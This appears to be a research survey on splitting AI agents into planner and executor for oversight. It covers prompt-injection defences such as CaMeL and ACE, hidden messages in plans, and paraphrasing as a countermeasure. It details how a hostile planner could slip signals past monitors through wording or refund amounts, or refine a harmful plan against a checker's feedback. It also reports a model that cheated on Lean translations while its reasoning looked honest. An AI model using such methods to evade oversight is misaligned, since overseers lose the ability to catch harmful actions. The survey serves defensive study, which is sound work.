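Using the same model as planner and executor doesn't weaken the limit. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, contain nothing about today's customer, so a fresh copy that receives one of 16 plans still has at most 16 behaviours.

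However, the copies may agree on what an odd choice of plan means. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Players can settle on the same option without communicating if they find the same options salient, but generally not otherwise.

*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) used a game to test whether one model can signal to another through written text. One copy of a model received two words, learned which was the target and described both. A second copy saw only the words and descriptions and had to name the target. The copies played each pair of words twice, with a different target each time, and succeeded only if the second copy was right both times. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Five of the seven models scored above 90% when they could signal openly. When the sender had to hide the signal and a checking model rejected obvious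 ones, five scored below 40%, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 92%. Two copies of the same model generally did better than two different models.

The game made coordination easier than it would be in the shop, because both copies knew they were playing. The checking model also looked only for signals that a casual reader would notice. *More than Independent* (2026) notes, based on earlier experiments, that copies agree less well on harder targets, such as one exact scheme for hiding a message. Using a different model as executor probably makes a private understanding less likely, but it doesn't reduce the number of bits available for one.

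### Chain of thought leaves a second route open

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) analyses the ordinary arrangement, in which one model reasons and then answers. The output $O$ depends on both the prompt $X$ and the chain of thought $Z$, so the conditional mutual information $I(X;O\mid Z)$ need not be zero. Separating the planner from the executor removes the direct route from $X$ to $O$.

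Suppose an overseer wants to predict some property $Y$ of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Reading the reasoning can improve on reading the prompt alone only if $I(O;Z\mid X)>0$, meaning that the reasoning carries some information about the output that the prompt doesn't. This isn't sufficient, because the information may be about something other than $Y$, such as how the program names its variables. For a yes-or-no property that the prompt leaves at even odds, the reasoning has to supply at least 0.12 bits about the property for a monitor to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90%, and 0.92 bits for 99%.

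Those figures are minimums even for an ideal monitor, which knows exactly how likely each output is after a given prompt and chain of thought and judges every output correctly. Real monitors fall short of this, according to Anwar and colleagues, because they misjudge what the model will do after its reasoning (the "information gap") and whether the output has the property in question (the "elicitation error").

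An overseer reading a plan faces both an information gap and elicitation error. The information gap almost disappears if the executor is simple software whose code the overseer can check, but recognising that a payment is fraudulent is still as hard as before. If the executor is a language model, a copy of it might be the best available reader of the plan. Anwar and colleagues show that using a model's own predictions of its output removes the information gap but not the elicitation error.

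Some uncertainty remains even for the ideal monitor, because the text may leave a choice open. In one example, the reasoning describes a correct algorithm, but a later coding decision determines whether the program crashes. Similarly, the plan "refund up to $50" leaves the amount open.

One of their experiments shows that legible reasoning guarantees little when a model's output can also depend on computation it doesn't write down. They trained a small model to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and rewarded any translation that compiled. By the end, 85% of its translations compiled without matching the original statement. The reasoning still looked like an honest attempt, and another model gave it full marks for legibility. A monitor that read the prompt and reasoning was right only 16% of the time about whether the model was cheating, though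 training had never rewarded the model for fooling it. A separate executor given only this reasoning would not have received the hidden decision to cheat, so it could not have carried it out.

However, an action can depend closely on text that the overseer can't understand. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a small model for solving equations, for making the monitor expect a wrong answer, and for reasoning that made its own answer predictable. One run had by far the strongest measured link between reasoning and answer, but the model had encoded its reasoning in a form the monitor couldn't follow. It also became much worse at solving the equations.

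*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes that a developer argue both that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its written reasoning and that monitoring would catch any written reasoning that made one possible. Under strict separation, the first claim concerns the executor instead, and the developer needs to show how much harm the executor could do after receiving an innocent plan.

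### What does not follow

The overseer may not foresee what a plan will cause. Separation ensures that, given the plan, the planner's other information doesn't help predict the action, but a human reader may still be unable to predict it from the plan. The consequences can be harder to predict than the action. For example, the planner may have information that a refund automatically cancels the customer's warranty, while the overseer sees only a reasonable refund.

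Plans that are harmless one at a time may be harmful together. Thirty refunds of $40 can each look justified and still send $1,200 to an accomplice. Rules that cap each payment but never check the total have the same weakness, which *Trident* addresses by letting its rules count calls and remember earlier values. Small influences can also build up without any obvious total to check. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies an AI that can act only by advising a person. Suppose each step counts 1% less than the one before, and the AI can shift the probabilities of what happens at each step by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The paper's bound still allows a loss of up to a tenth of everything the person could have gained.

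The executor may also misbehave on its own, because nothing in the mathematics makes it follow the plan. If the planner always writes the same plan, $H(P)=0$ and the planner can't steer anything, but a language model carrying out that plan can still misread it, ignore it or obey an instruction on a web page. Using one model in both roles adds a danger, because an executor that shares the planner's bad aims can pursue them without any message from the planner.

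## How do agents built against prompt injection keep planning and acting apart?

Some of the most detailed designs for separating planning from action come from security researchers who trust the planner and want to protect it from prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the rule that untrusted text a model has read must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects, but an attacker can still change something in each design.

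### Sending a schedule to the boss

In their example, an assistant has to send today's schedule to its user's boss, John Doe. Suppose an attacker has already sent the user a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its description.

The customer-service chatbot with its short list of actions follows the most restricted design, the action selector. The listed actions may have blanks for the model to fill in. For this request, the developers would need to have written an action such as "email one day's calendar to a contact". Ordinary software would then copy the calendar into the email. The attacker's text would reach John Doe with the rest of the schedule, but the assistant's model would never read it. However, developers have to foresee every useful request, which gives up much of the benefit of a language model.

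In plan-then-execute, the plan fixes John Doe's address and the two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to send the email, before the model reads the calendar. The plan leaves the body of the email blank, so instructions planted in the calendar can make the model write anything there, such as a false schedule or a request to approve a payment, but they can't change the recipient.

The recipient is safe only because the plan already names him. If the user says "notify my regular collaborators", the assistant must find the recipients in the user's mail, and an attacker who can send mail may influence the result. If the user is replying to the attacker, the attacker only needs to control the body of the email to steal data, because planted text can make the model encode private information in invisible characters. Powerful tools create a similar risk. Even if an assistant that tidies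 files commits to using only "find" and "move" commands, planted text could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

The dual LLM design, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, takes the reading away from the planner. Symbolic variables let the planner handle text it never reads:

1. The privileged model asks for today's calendar. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, fetches it, stores the text under a name such as `$CALENDAR`, and gives the model only the name.
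2. The privileged model asks for a tidy version of `$CALENDAR`. The orchestrator passes the actual text to the quarantined model and stores its answer as `$BODY`.
3. The privileged model asks to send `$BODY` to John Doe. The orchestrator replaces the name with the text as it makes the call.

The attacker can still control the body by misleading the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, and the privileged model never reads what it wrote. Developers can reduce the attacker's influence further by restricting the quarantined model's answers. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices, and a separate call to a model examines each file and returns only yes or no. A malicious file can then cause the model to count it as an invoice, but it can't affect the model's answers about the other files.

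In code-then-execute, the planner writes all of these steps as a program before any of them runs. In the schedule example, the attacker can still change the body of the message but not its recipient. Because a program can include loops and conditions, it can handle a list of collaborators even when nobody yet knows how long the list is. However, the planner still reads the user's request, so hostile text that the user has pasted into it can change the program.

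### Tags on the data

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines code-then-execute with checks on the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works using a plan much like this one:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The planner writes this program in a restricted form of Python, after reading the user's request but none of the messages. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes every tool call. The quarantined model works like a function that takes text and returns a value, in this case an email address.

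In this plan, the attacker can change the recipient. Anyone who can post in the channel can write that Bob has a new address. The quarantined model may then return the attacker's address, and the interpreter, following the plan, will send the message there.

CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter tracks which values each result depends on. Before each tool call, a short function called a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or blocks the call. One policy might block a call if the recipient's address came from a chat channel. Another might block a call that would send private data to anyone not permitted to read it.

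### Checking the whole plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies when the program reaches each tool call, so a plan can fail at its last step after the earlier ones have taken effect. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the whole program before it runs. In one of their examples, a company requires approval from its incident-response team before anyone cuts a computer off from the network. An agent might analyse an alert at length and only then try to disconnect the computer without approval.

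CaMeLoT converts the planner's program into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the possible moves between them. Software called a model checker then examines every path through the map for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planner, which revises and resubmits the program until it passes or the attempts run out. Rules can also cover the whole run, such as "Every ticket that is opened must eventually be closed", which no check on a single call could enforce. The map lets each loop repeat any number of times, so the checker may reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values can't be checked until the program runs.

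In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) assume a stronger attacker, who controls some of the agent's tools. An assistant may use apps from many developers, and its planner normally reads the apps' descriptions to decide which to call. The researchers attacked an earlier system, IsolateGPT, by giving it two apps that calculate taxi fares. One app's description included an instruction to leave out the other app, and the planner followed it.

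In ACE, the planner isn't told which apps are available. For the request "load file.txt and summarise it", it invents two apps, DocumentLoader and TextSummarizer, and specifies what each should take in and return. It then writes a short program that uses them. This is the abstract plan, and nothing in it can come from an app's description.

A second stage turns it into a concrete plan by matching each invented app to a real one. Software first discards apps whose descriptions are too different. A model then judges each remaining pair separately, so an app's description can't count against a rival. (It can still exaggerate what its own app does.)

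Before anything runs, ACE chooses which real apps to use. If several combinations would fit, it prefers one over another when the privileges it needs, such as access to files or the network, are a strict subset of the other's. ACE then traces where data could go. In one example, a plan loads bank details and passes them to an email app. The details are labeled "financial" and the email app has clearance only for "personal" data, so ACE rejects the plan. This check relies on the user to label the data correctly, and a leak can go undetected if a label is missing.

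Execution happens in isolated compartments. One process works through the plan but can't call apps itself. It sends its requests to an orchestrator, which starts each app in its own container with only the privileges it needs, checks the types of its inputs and outputs, and passes the result back. Apps can't send messages to each other directly.

Li and colleagues tested ACE on 1,054 cases from the benchmark InjecAgent, in which one app returns text meant to trigger a second, malicious app. ACE never ran the malicious app, as expected, because its planning models never read an app's output. But the test measured only whether the malicious app ran, so it doesn't show how often planted text could corrupt the answer. Planning without knowing the available apps also caused some failures. The best pair of models matched the right app in 82.1% of cases and completed the user's task in 75.2%.

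### How a branch leaks a bit

Security is hard to define for these agents because a useful agent discloses private information on purpose. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests reveals when its user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) proposed a definition that allows for such disclosure and used it to judge 25 small example agents. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the results.

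Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks, but whose language model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The comparison starts with two runs of the real agent in which the attacker sends the same text and only the user's secrets differ. If the attacker sees different results, the agent has leaked something about the secrets. The agent is still "relatively secure" if the attacker could also have told those secrets apart by sending some text to the reference agent.

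Suppose the assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A planted instruction to send the calendar then gives the attacker nothing new, since they could have got it by requesting a meeting. But an instruction to include the user's password-reset code could expose something they couldn't otherwise get, because no email would make the reference agent send it.

The verdicts on dual LLM agents show that tags can prevent leaks. One agent gives the quarantined model the user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks it for a reply, and sends the reply to the attacker. Without tags, this agent leaks the notes, because text planted in the email can make the quarantined model quote them.

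Tags mark the notes, and any answer based on them, as private. The agent refuses to send private values, so it is secure however the quarantined model behaves. But it also refuses to send a legitimate reply that reveals nothing, because that reply carries the same tag. And if the attacker can see what the agent refused to send, the agent leaks again.

A third agent has the same tags, but its plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. The answer is private, but the digits have no private tag because the planner wrote them into the program before anyone read the notes. The interpreter therefore sends the digit. The tags record which data a value was made from, but they don't record which line of the program ran, and here that depends on the private answer. An attacker could plant text instructing the quarantined model to choose 1 only if the notes mention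 an illness, and so learn whether they do. A choice among 16 constants could leak four bits in the same way.

The obvious remedy is to tag everything inside a branch with its condition's tag. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to do this, which Dongol doesn't model. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that tracking conditions is easy to get wrong, because CaMeL updates a variable's tag only in the branch that runs. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a program sets the variable `rich` to true, changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low, and emails an outsider if `rich` is still true. When the balance is high, the line that changes `rich` never runs, so the interpreter doesn't tag `rich` as depending on the balance and allows the email. No email goes out when the balance is low, so the outsider can tell whether the balance is high or low.

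Garby and colleagues found another leak outside CaMeL's interpreter, in the ordinary loop that runs it and tries again after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

Their alternative is a small programming language in which every value has a label and every operation passes the labels on. A machine-checked proof covers all programs in the language, including agents that write and run code, except for what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. On a set of banking tasks, an agent written in this language resisted attacks in 1,294 of 1,296 attacked runs.

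### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

A CaMeL agent can also lose its protection when it hands work to another agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (October 2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. An orchestrator could call one agent to read a database and another to send emails and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

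The instruction didn't affect the first two plans, because neither planner read the data. But the orchestrator agent's program pasted the summary into a request to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, and wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the email. The researchers call this "boundary laundering". The orchestrator agent kept the text from its own planner, but its executor for that step was another agent, whose planner did read the text.

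They also prove that the problem is general, assuming each agent can pass one tool's result to another. In any hierarchy of two or more such agents, if at least one tool returns untrusted data, there is some user request for which that data can change an agent's plan.

Multi-CaMeL gives each request between agents two parts. One is an instruction for the receiving planner to read. The interpreter rejects this instruction if it depends on any tool's output. The other is a set of named values, sent with their tags, that the receiving agent's program can use but its planner can't read.

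The researchers tested this with five language models on 949 attacked cases each. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average. Running CaMeL separately in each agent reduced the average to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to 0.0%. Every attack that succeeded against the separate version used boundary laundering.

Those averages combine very different results for individual models. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5, though the GPT-5.5 result may only mean that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. Real attackers would adapt their methods to the defence. The argument that untrusted data can't reach a planner is stronger evidence for multi-CaMeL, but it depends on an interpreter that still misses some of the dependencies Garby and colleagues identified. The tests also used no data policies, so they don't show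 how well the tags would protect private information.

On a separate set of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. The losses were smaller for the two strongest models, at 13.4 and 0.85 points.

### If the planner has bad aims

An overseer who distrusts the planner still benefits from much of this design. The whole program exists before the first tool call, so the overseer can read it, run a model checker on it and reject it before it has any effect. The interpreter can't do anything that isn't in the program. Del Rosario and colleagues also recommend giving the executor only the tool that the current step needs, which limits the damage from a bad step, whoever wrote it.

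The planner also has less information when it writes the plan. In the shop, a planner with bad aims could read a customer's file and pick out someone unlikely to complain. A CaMeL planner never reads the file, so it would have to write its criterion into the program, perhaps as a prompt asking the quarantined model whether this customer tends to complain. An overseer could see that prompt, but would need to read every branch and prompt in the program, including branches that will probably never run. The prompts need particular care if the same model serves as both planner and quarantined model, as in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, because the quarantined model might pick up a meaning in a prompt that the overseer misses.

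Trusting the planner is a weakness when tags are meant to show which values are safe. CaMeLoT treats any value the planner writes directly into the program as trusted. This makes sense if the danger comes from the data, but a hostile planner could write in an accomplice's address, and a rule requiring a trusted recipient would accept it. Rules about who may read a piece of data protect better against a hostile planner, as long as someone other than the planner sets them. ACE's check would also keep bank details out of an email app that lacks clearance, even if the planner tried to send them there.

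CaMeLoT describes any forbidden path it finds in a plan so that the planner can fix the mistake. A hostile planner could also use these descriptions to learn what the checker catches, and keep revising until a harmful plan passes.

Dongol's definition doesn't protect against a bad plan, because the reference agent runs the same plan. If the planner writes a program that emails the user's reset code to an attacker, the reference agent leaks the code too, so the real agent still counts as relatively secure. Dongol states that the guarantee doesn't cover an untrusted planner.

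Another of Dongol's results concerns how an overseer should approve actions. If the user approves the agent's next email without specifying its contents, a planted instruction can make the agent send private data first. That uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply the user wanted. Approving the exact email prevents this, though an attacker who can measure when it arrives may still learn something. In the schedule example, the program contains only a variable where the body should be, so an overseer who approves the program has approved an email that nobody has read.

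## Can a readable plan carry hidden messages, and does rewriting remove them?

An overseer can read every word of a plan and still miss a message hidden in its wording. For example, a planner can write an instruction to refund $40 on order 311 in many ways, and the overseer has no reason to care which one it chooses. If the executor attaches a private meaning to that choice, the planner can send it a hidden message through an instruction that is accurate and harmless.

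Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, distinguish three behaviours that people easily confuse:

- In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has inside text that looks innocent.
- In encoded reasoning, a model works through a problem in a form that people can't read, but makes no attempt to disguise this.
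- In steganographic reasoning, a model works through one problem inside text that appears to be about another, and uses the hidden steps as its notes.

Encoded reasoning is the easiest of these to deal with in a plan, because an overseer can reject any plan that makes no sense. It may not be deliberate, since one form Schulz lists is linguistic drift, in which a model's writing moves away from ordinary language.

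Steganographic reasoning mainly threatens an overseer who relies on the chain of thought. On a hard task the model has to write out its intermediate steps, and hiding them in innocent text would let it finish the task unobserved. A planner rarely needs to hide its reasoning in the plan itself. The shop's planner can decide which customers to favour in a page of reasoning that never reaches the executor. The plan then has to carry only the conclusion to the executor, so steganographic messaging is enough.

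The message can also be short, since even one bit can do serious harm. A capable executor could work out the details of a fraud on its own and need only a signal to begin. Short messages are also generally harder to detect by the traditional method, which looks for statistical differences from innocent text (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026, *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*).

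A hidden message can affect what the executor does only if the executor can understand it. Payment software that reads only an order number and an amount ignores the rest of the plan's wording, so a message hidden in that wording can't change the refund. But if the plan includes text for the software to copy into an email, a hidden message could still reach the recipient.

### How easily models learn each behaviour

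Schulz and colleagues compared the three behaviours in September 2026. In the test of steganographic reasoning, a model had to answer an ordinary request while secretly tracking a second problem, such as which of five cups covers a ball after a series of moves. It had to record each step of the second problem in its answer without making the answer look odd. In the messaging test, the prompt supplied the values to hide, so the model had nothing to work out. In the encoded reasoning test, the model wrote its working in illegible form, with no ordinary answer around it.

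The researchers switched off the models' normal chain of thought, so any written working had to appear in the answer. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the answers and rated how out of place anything in them seemed. The researchers then tried three ways of producing each behaviour: showing the model a few examples, rewarding it for success (reinforcement learning), and training it on correct answers (fine-tuning).

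| | Encoded reasoning | Steganographic messaging | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only, eight models | Improved answers to the cups problem for GPT-5.5 alone | Several models accurate and inconspicuous | Improved answers to the cups problem for no model |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B | Near-perfect almost at once | Near-perfect within about 100 steps | 69% accurate after 760 steps (guessing gives 50%) |
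| Fine-tuning, six models: steps needed for 95% accuracy | At most 200 | 300 to 2,100 | 900 to 10,200 in six of 11 runs; not reached in the other five |

When fine-tuning produced steganographic reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging did. Most of the unsuccessful runs continued for about ten times as long as messaging needed, though two stopped at twice as long. The six models ranged from 30 billion to 975 billion parameters, and the largest was among those that failed.

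In the failed runs, the models recorded the first few steps correctly and then did little better than guessing. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those early steps without writing anything down and then recorded them, which is messaging. In the successful runs, the models did seem to use their hidden notes. When the researchers changed one value in the notes beyond the first three or four steps, no model got back to the correct sequence, and most carried the error forward.

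The researchers suggest that steganographic reasoning is difficult because the model has to do too much at once. For each hidden step, it must read its previous note, work out the next one and hide it while writing a sensible answer to a different question. They did not test this explanation directly.

Schulz and colleagues found one exception, when the visible task was a packing puzzle that called for many arbitrary combinations of items. Nothing in the puzzle dictated which combinations to try, so hiding information in them didn't interfere with solving it. GPT-5.5 needed only examples to learn to hide its working this way. It solved a hidden 24-step problem 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing any working. The small Qwen model recorded its working with 100% accuracy after about 20 training steps of reinforcement learning. A much larger Qwen model learned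 to keep hidden notes even though the researchers rewarded only its final answer and an inconspicuous text. Schulz and colleagues warn that the transcripts of real agents are full of similar choices, such as variable names in a program.

These results are much more encouraging for overseers who read long chains of thought than for those who read plans. Hiding a whole line of reasoning was difficult on most tasks, but all three methods produced steganographic messaging, and every model the researchers fine-tuned learned it.

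However, the experiment relied on a shared rule for hiding the values, which a planner and an executor might not have. In most of the tests, the researchers supplied the rule and used software to read the values back. In another version, a model invented its own rule, and a fresh copy of the model recovered 99% of the hidden values after 140 steps of training, but that copy had received a description of the rule. Under strict separation, the planner could send such a description only in the plan. Otherwise, the executor would have to guess the rule, as some models did in Shirnin and Kudelya's word game, or already know it, perhaps because developers trained the two together.

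The apparent difficulty of steganographic reasoning may also not last. The researchers tested the strongest models only with examples, the weakest of the three methods, and trained smaller ones. When only some models succeeded with examples or reinforcement learning, they were the more capable ones.

### What paraphrasing removed in 2023

If a message depends on arbitrary choices of wording, changing the wording should destroy it. A paraphraser is a model that rewrites a text to keep its meaning and remove anything hidden in how it is expressed. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much information could survive this treatment. Their experiment had four stages:

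1. An encoder answers a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder tries to recover the bits from the rewritten answer.
4. A separate model judges the quality of the answer before and after rewriting.

The last stage keeps the comparison fair. Without it, the encoder could hide many bits in a useless answer, and the paraphraser could remove all of them by deleting the whole answer.

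Roger and Greenblatt wanted an upper limit on how much hidden information a model could get past the paraphraser. They wrote programs to hide messages instead of training models to do it. The programs could call language models without limit and use a method agreed beforehand. If the programs hide messages at least as well as any model would, no model could get more through than they did. The researchers assumed this, but acknowledged that advanced AI might find better methods than theirs.

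They also let the paraphraser move second, arguing that in practice developers would finish training the powerful model, freeze its weights, and only then train a paraphraser to work against it. They therefore left out methods that exploit a particular paraphraser's weaknesses, since further training could correct those. They also left out attempts to trick the paraphraser into disobeying its instructions. They prompted an existing model to paraphrase rather than training one.

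It matters whether paraphrasing starts before or after the agents learn to communicate, because the planner and executor may keep adapting once the paraphraser is in place. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that rewriting cut one agent's success at recovering another's secret from 98.8% to 45% (chance was 25%), but three pairs of agents whose messages were paraphrased from the start still learned to communicate. They depended on the receiving agent's memory of earlier exchanges, which is a good reason to start the executor on each plan with no memory of earlier ones.

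### How to read "3 bits per kilobyte"

To put a number on what got through, Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the decoder recovered the entire message. If the message has $n$ bits and the decoder gets all of it right a fraction $f$ of the time, they estimate the capacity of the hidden channel as

$$C = n - h(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1).$$

Here $h(f)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $f$. The first term is the amount of information a perfect channel would carry. The second subtracts the uncertainty about whether the decoder succeeded, and the third subtracts the uncertainty about the message when it failed, assuming every failure scrambles the message completely. For long messages, the result is roughly $fn$.

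Suppose the decoder recovers a 30-bit message once in 20 attempts. The formula gives only about 1.2 bits per answer, even though one answer in 20 carries the whole message, which is enough to pick out one possibility from about a billion. The average therefore understates the danger if a planner has many chances and loses nothing by failing.

Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-4 and weaker models to encode hidden messages in answers to 256 general instructions and 254 mathematics problems, then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase the answers. Several methods could hide multiple bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality, but after paraphrasing almost all of them carried fewer than 2 bits per answer. The average answer length ranged from about 750 to 1,300 characters, depending on the model and the questions. The paper's headline figure after paraphrasing is 3 bits per kilobyte (about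 1,000 characters).

That figure depends on two further conditions. The paraphraser saw the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it, and a separate check penalised answers that looked abnormal. The check was necessary because some blatant methods got through the paraphraser.

At this rate, a plan of four kilobytes, or about 650 words, would carry at most 12 hidden bits. That is enough to select one of $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ messages, so the planner could identify a single customer in a shop that has 4,000. A hundred such plans would carry up to 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes, enough for a sentence or two of ordinary text. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so it would need five plans.

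These totals assume that someone can combine the hidden bits from separate plans. An executor that forgets each plan before it receives the next gets an average of 12 bits per plan and can't assemble the 1,200. But it can if it saves notes to a file, and so can an accomplice outside the shop who sees text from all 100 plans. Shorter plans help in either case, because at a constant rate a plan half as long carries half as many hidden bits.

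The hidden bits come on top of whatever the plan says openly, and 3 bits per kilobyte is a measurement rather than a guarantee. The paraphraser in that measurement was only one generation behind the strongest encoder. Roger and Greenblatt warned that rewriting might work much less well if that gap became large, and developers who distrust a 2026 planner may have to rewrite its plans with a much weaker model that they do trust.

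### What rewriting damages

Rewriting can lose details that the executor needs. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrites kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage in quality over GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answers, which shows that the paraphraser was not just solving the problems again. On the general instructions, however, rewriting reduced the score by 8%. Roger and Greenblatt estimated that, at October 2023 prices and speeds, rewriting GPT-4's output would add about 5% to the cost and 50% to the waiting time.

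Anwar and colleagues tested rewriting in a setup similar to a planner and an executor. A model summarized a loan application and then, in a separate step, used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers had trained the model to hide one fact about the applicant in the summary. The model was right every time with that fact, but could have been right only about 70% of the time without it. They tried six ways of hiding the fact, two each in the formatting, wording and meaning of the summary.

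They then compared a light rewrite with an aggressive one. After the light rewrite, decisions fell to guesswork for only one of the six methods and were still right 84% to 100% of the time for the other five. The aggressive rewrite weakened all four methods that used formatting or wording, but it also lost or changed important details in 16% of the summaries. In one case, it relabeled annual expenses as monthly, making the applicant's costs 12 times too high.

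The researchers also gave a model aggressively rewritten versions of summaries that contained no hidden fact. The model correctly rejected 59% of bad applications, down from 67%, and correctly approved 74% of good ones, up from 71%. The rewrites had made precise figures vague, and the lost figures often counted against the applicant, so even an honest paraphraser can push decisions in one direction.

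This kind of error matters even more in a plan than in a summary. If a paraphraser turns order 311 into order 312, the wrong customer gets the money. Developers can have software copy order numbers, amounts and addresses unchanged, but then paraphrasing won't remove messages hidden in those fields, which are the parts of the plan with the most direct effect.

### What rewriting cannot reach

A paraphraser that preserves a plan's meaning also preserves any message carried by that meaning. In the loan experiment, when the hidden fact was in the summary's content, decisions were still right at least 95% of the time after aggressive rewriting. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, also found that messages hidden in meaning survive rewriting better than messages hidden in wording.

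In the shop, the planner may use the choice between a $40 and a $60 refund as a signal. The paraphraser can't change the amount without changing the plan. The overseer sees the amount but can't tell from the text that it is also a signal.

Sometimes the paraphraser could make a different choice in principle but isn't capable enough. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number in a piece of cryptographic code. The paraphraser may identify this number as a possible hidden message and still be unable to produce another that works. In other cases it can't interpret the text well enough. To reorder two steps in a program, it has to determine whether the second depends on the first, which may require analyzing the whole program.

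A stronger paraphraser would handle these cases better, but it might be harder to trust. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser too weak to read hidden messages and carry them into its rewrite. A copy of the planner would understand the plan very well, but it might also recognise a message and keep it. The paraphraser can also introduce mistakes or messages of its own, so the overseer should read the rewritten plan, which is what the executor receives.

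Developers can avoid some of these problems by giving the planner fewer choices. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising unusual choices where a standard one exists, for example by requiring prime numbers to come from a common library. In the shop, software could look up the price of order 311 and refund exactly that amount, so the planner would choose only which order to refund. Ten independent steps can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, so their sequence could carry almost 22 bits. Software that always sorts the steps removes all of those bits without needing to decode them.

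Taken further, this approach makes a paraphraser unnecessary. If the planner has to pick one of the shop's 16 templates, software can keep only the number of the chosen template and write out the plan in a fixed form. The wording then can't carry a message from the planner, and only the visible choice of template remains.

### Testing a plan on two executors

Developers have also used paraphrasing to test whether a model hides anything in its reasoning. In Anthropic's version of the test, it trains two copies of an earlier model on a newly trained model's reasoning, one on the original text and one on a paraphrase. If the copies do equally well, the original wording probably contained nothing important. Anwar and colleagues object that the copies would also do equally well if the paraphraser failed to remove a hidden message. If the copy trained on the paraphrase does worse, the rewriting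 may simply have damaged the reasoning.

They propose looking at what a text enables its readers to do. One reader, the receiver, may know how to decode a hidden message. The other, which they call the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Let $I_{\text{rec}}$ be the improvement in the receiver's performance on some task when it can read the text, and $I_{\text{sen}}$ the same improvement for the sentinel. The "steganographic gap" is

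$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}.$$

The gap is zero if both readers benefit equally. In one experiment, the receiver was a model trained to reason in code words, and reading the text raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel without the code words gained only about 8% as much. The test doesn't require anyone to decode the message or to know what innocent text from that model would look like.

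This test works well for an agent with a separate planner because the plan is a self-contained text. An overseer can give the same plan to the real executor and to a trusted model, each in a sandbox with the same files and tools, and compare what they do. If only the real executor sends money to an unfamiliar account, the plan may have contained a message that the trusted model couldn't detect. Or the real executor may have misread the plan or had harmful goals of its own. Running the real executor again on a harmless plan that the planner didn't write would help distinguish these explanations.

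The comparison can fail in several ways. A gap may appear only because the sentinel is less capable than the receiver, so Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels. A test that checks only refunds won't reveal a message about customers' addresses. An executor that recognises the test can ignore the message until the test is over. If the message concerns something the executor should do next month, nothing unusual would happen in the sandbox.

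## Can joint training teach a planner and an executor a private code?

A planner can send hidden messages only to an executor that can decode them, and training the two together can teach them a shared code without anyone designing it or describing it to either one. If developers reward the planner whenever the executor gets a good result, they reward any wording that helps, including wording that conveys something the overseer wanted left out.

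Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, showed a language model learning a private code under ordinary training. Anwar and colleagues later modelled their loan task on this experiment.

### The loan experiment

The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. Each loan application took two steps:

1. The model read an application for a $5,000 loan and listed the factors most relevant to a good decision, without giving a decision.
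2. The model received its own summary, but not the application, and answered "accept" or "reject".

The summary served as the plan, and one model was both planner and executor. The model had no private reasoning space, so a monitor could read everything it wrote.

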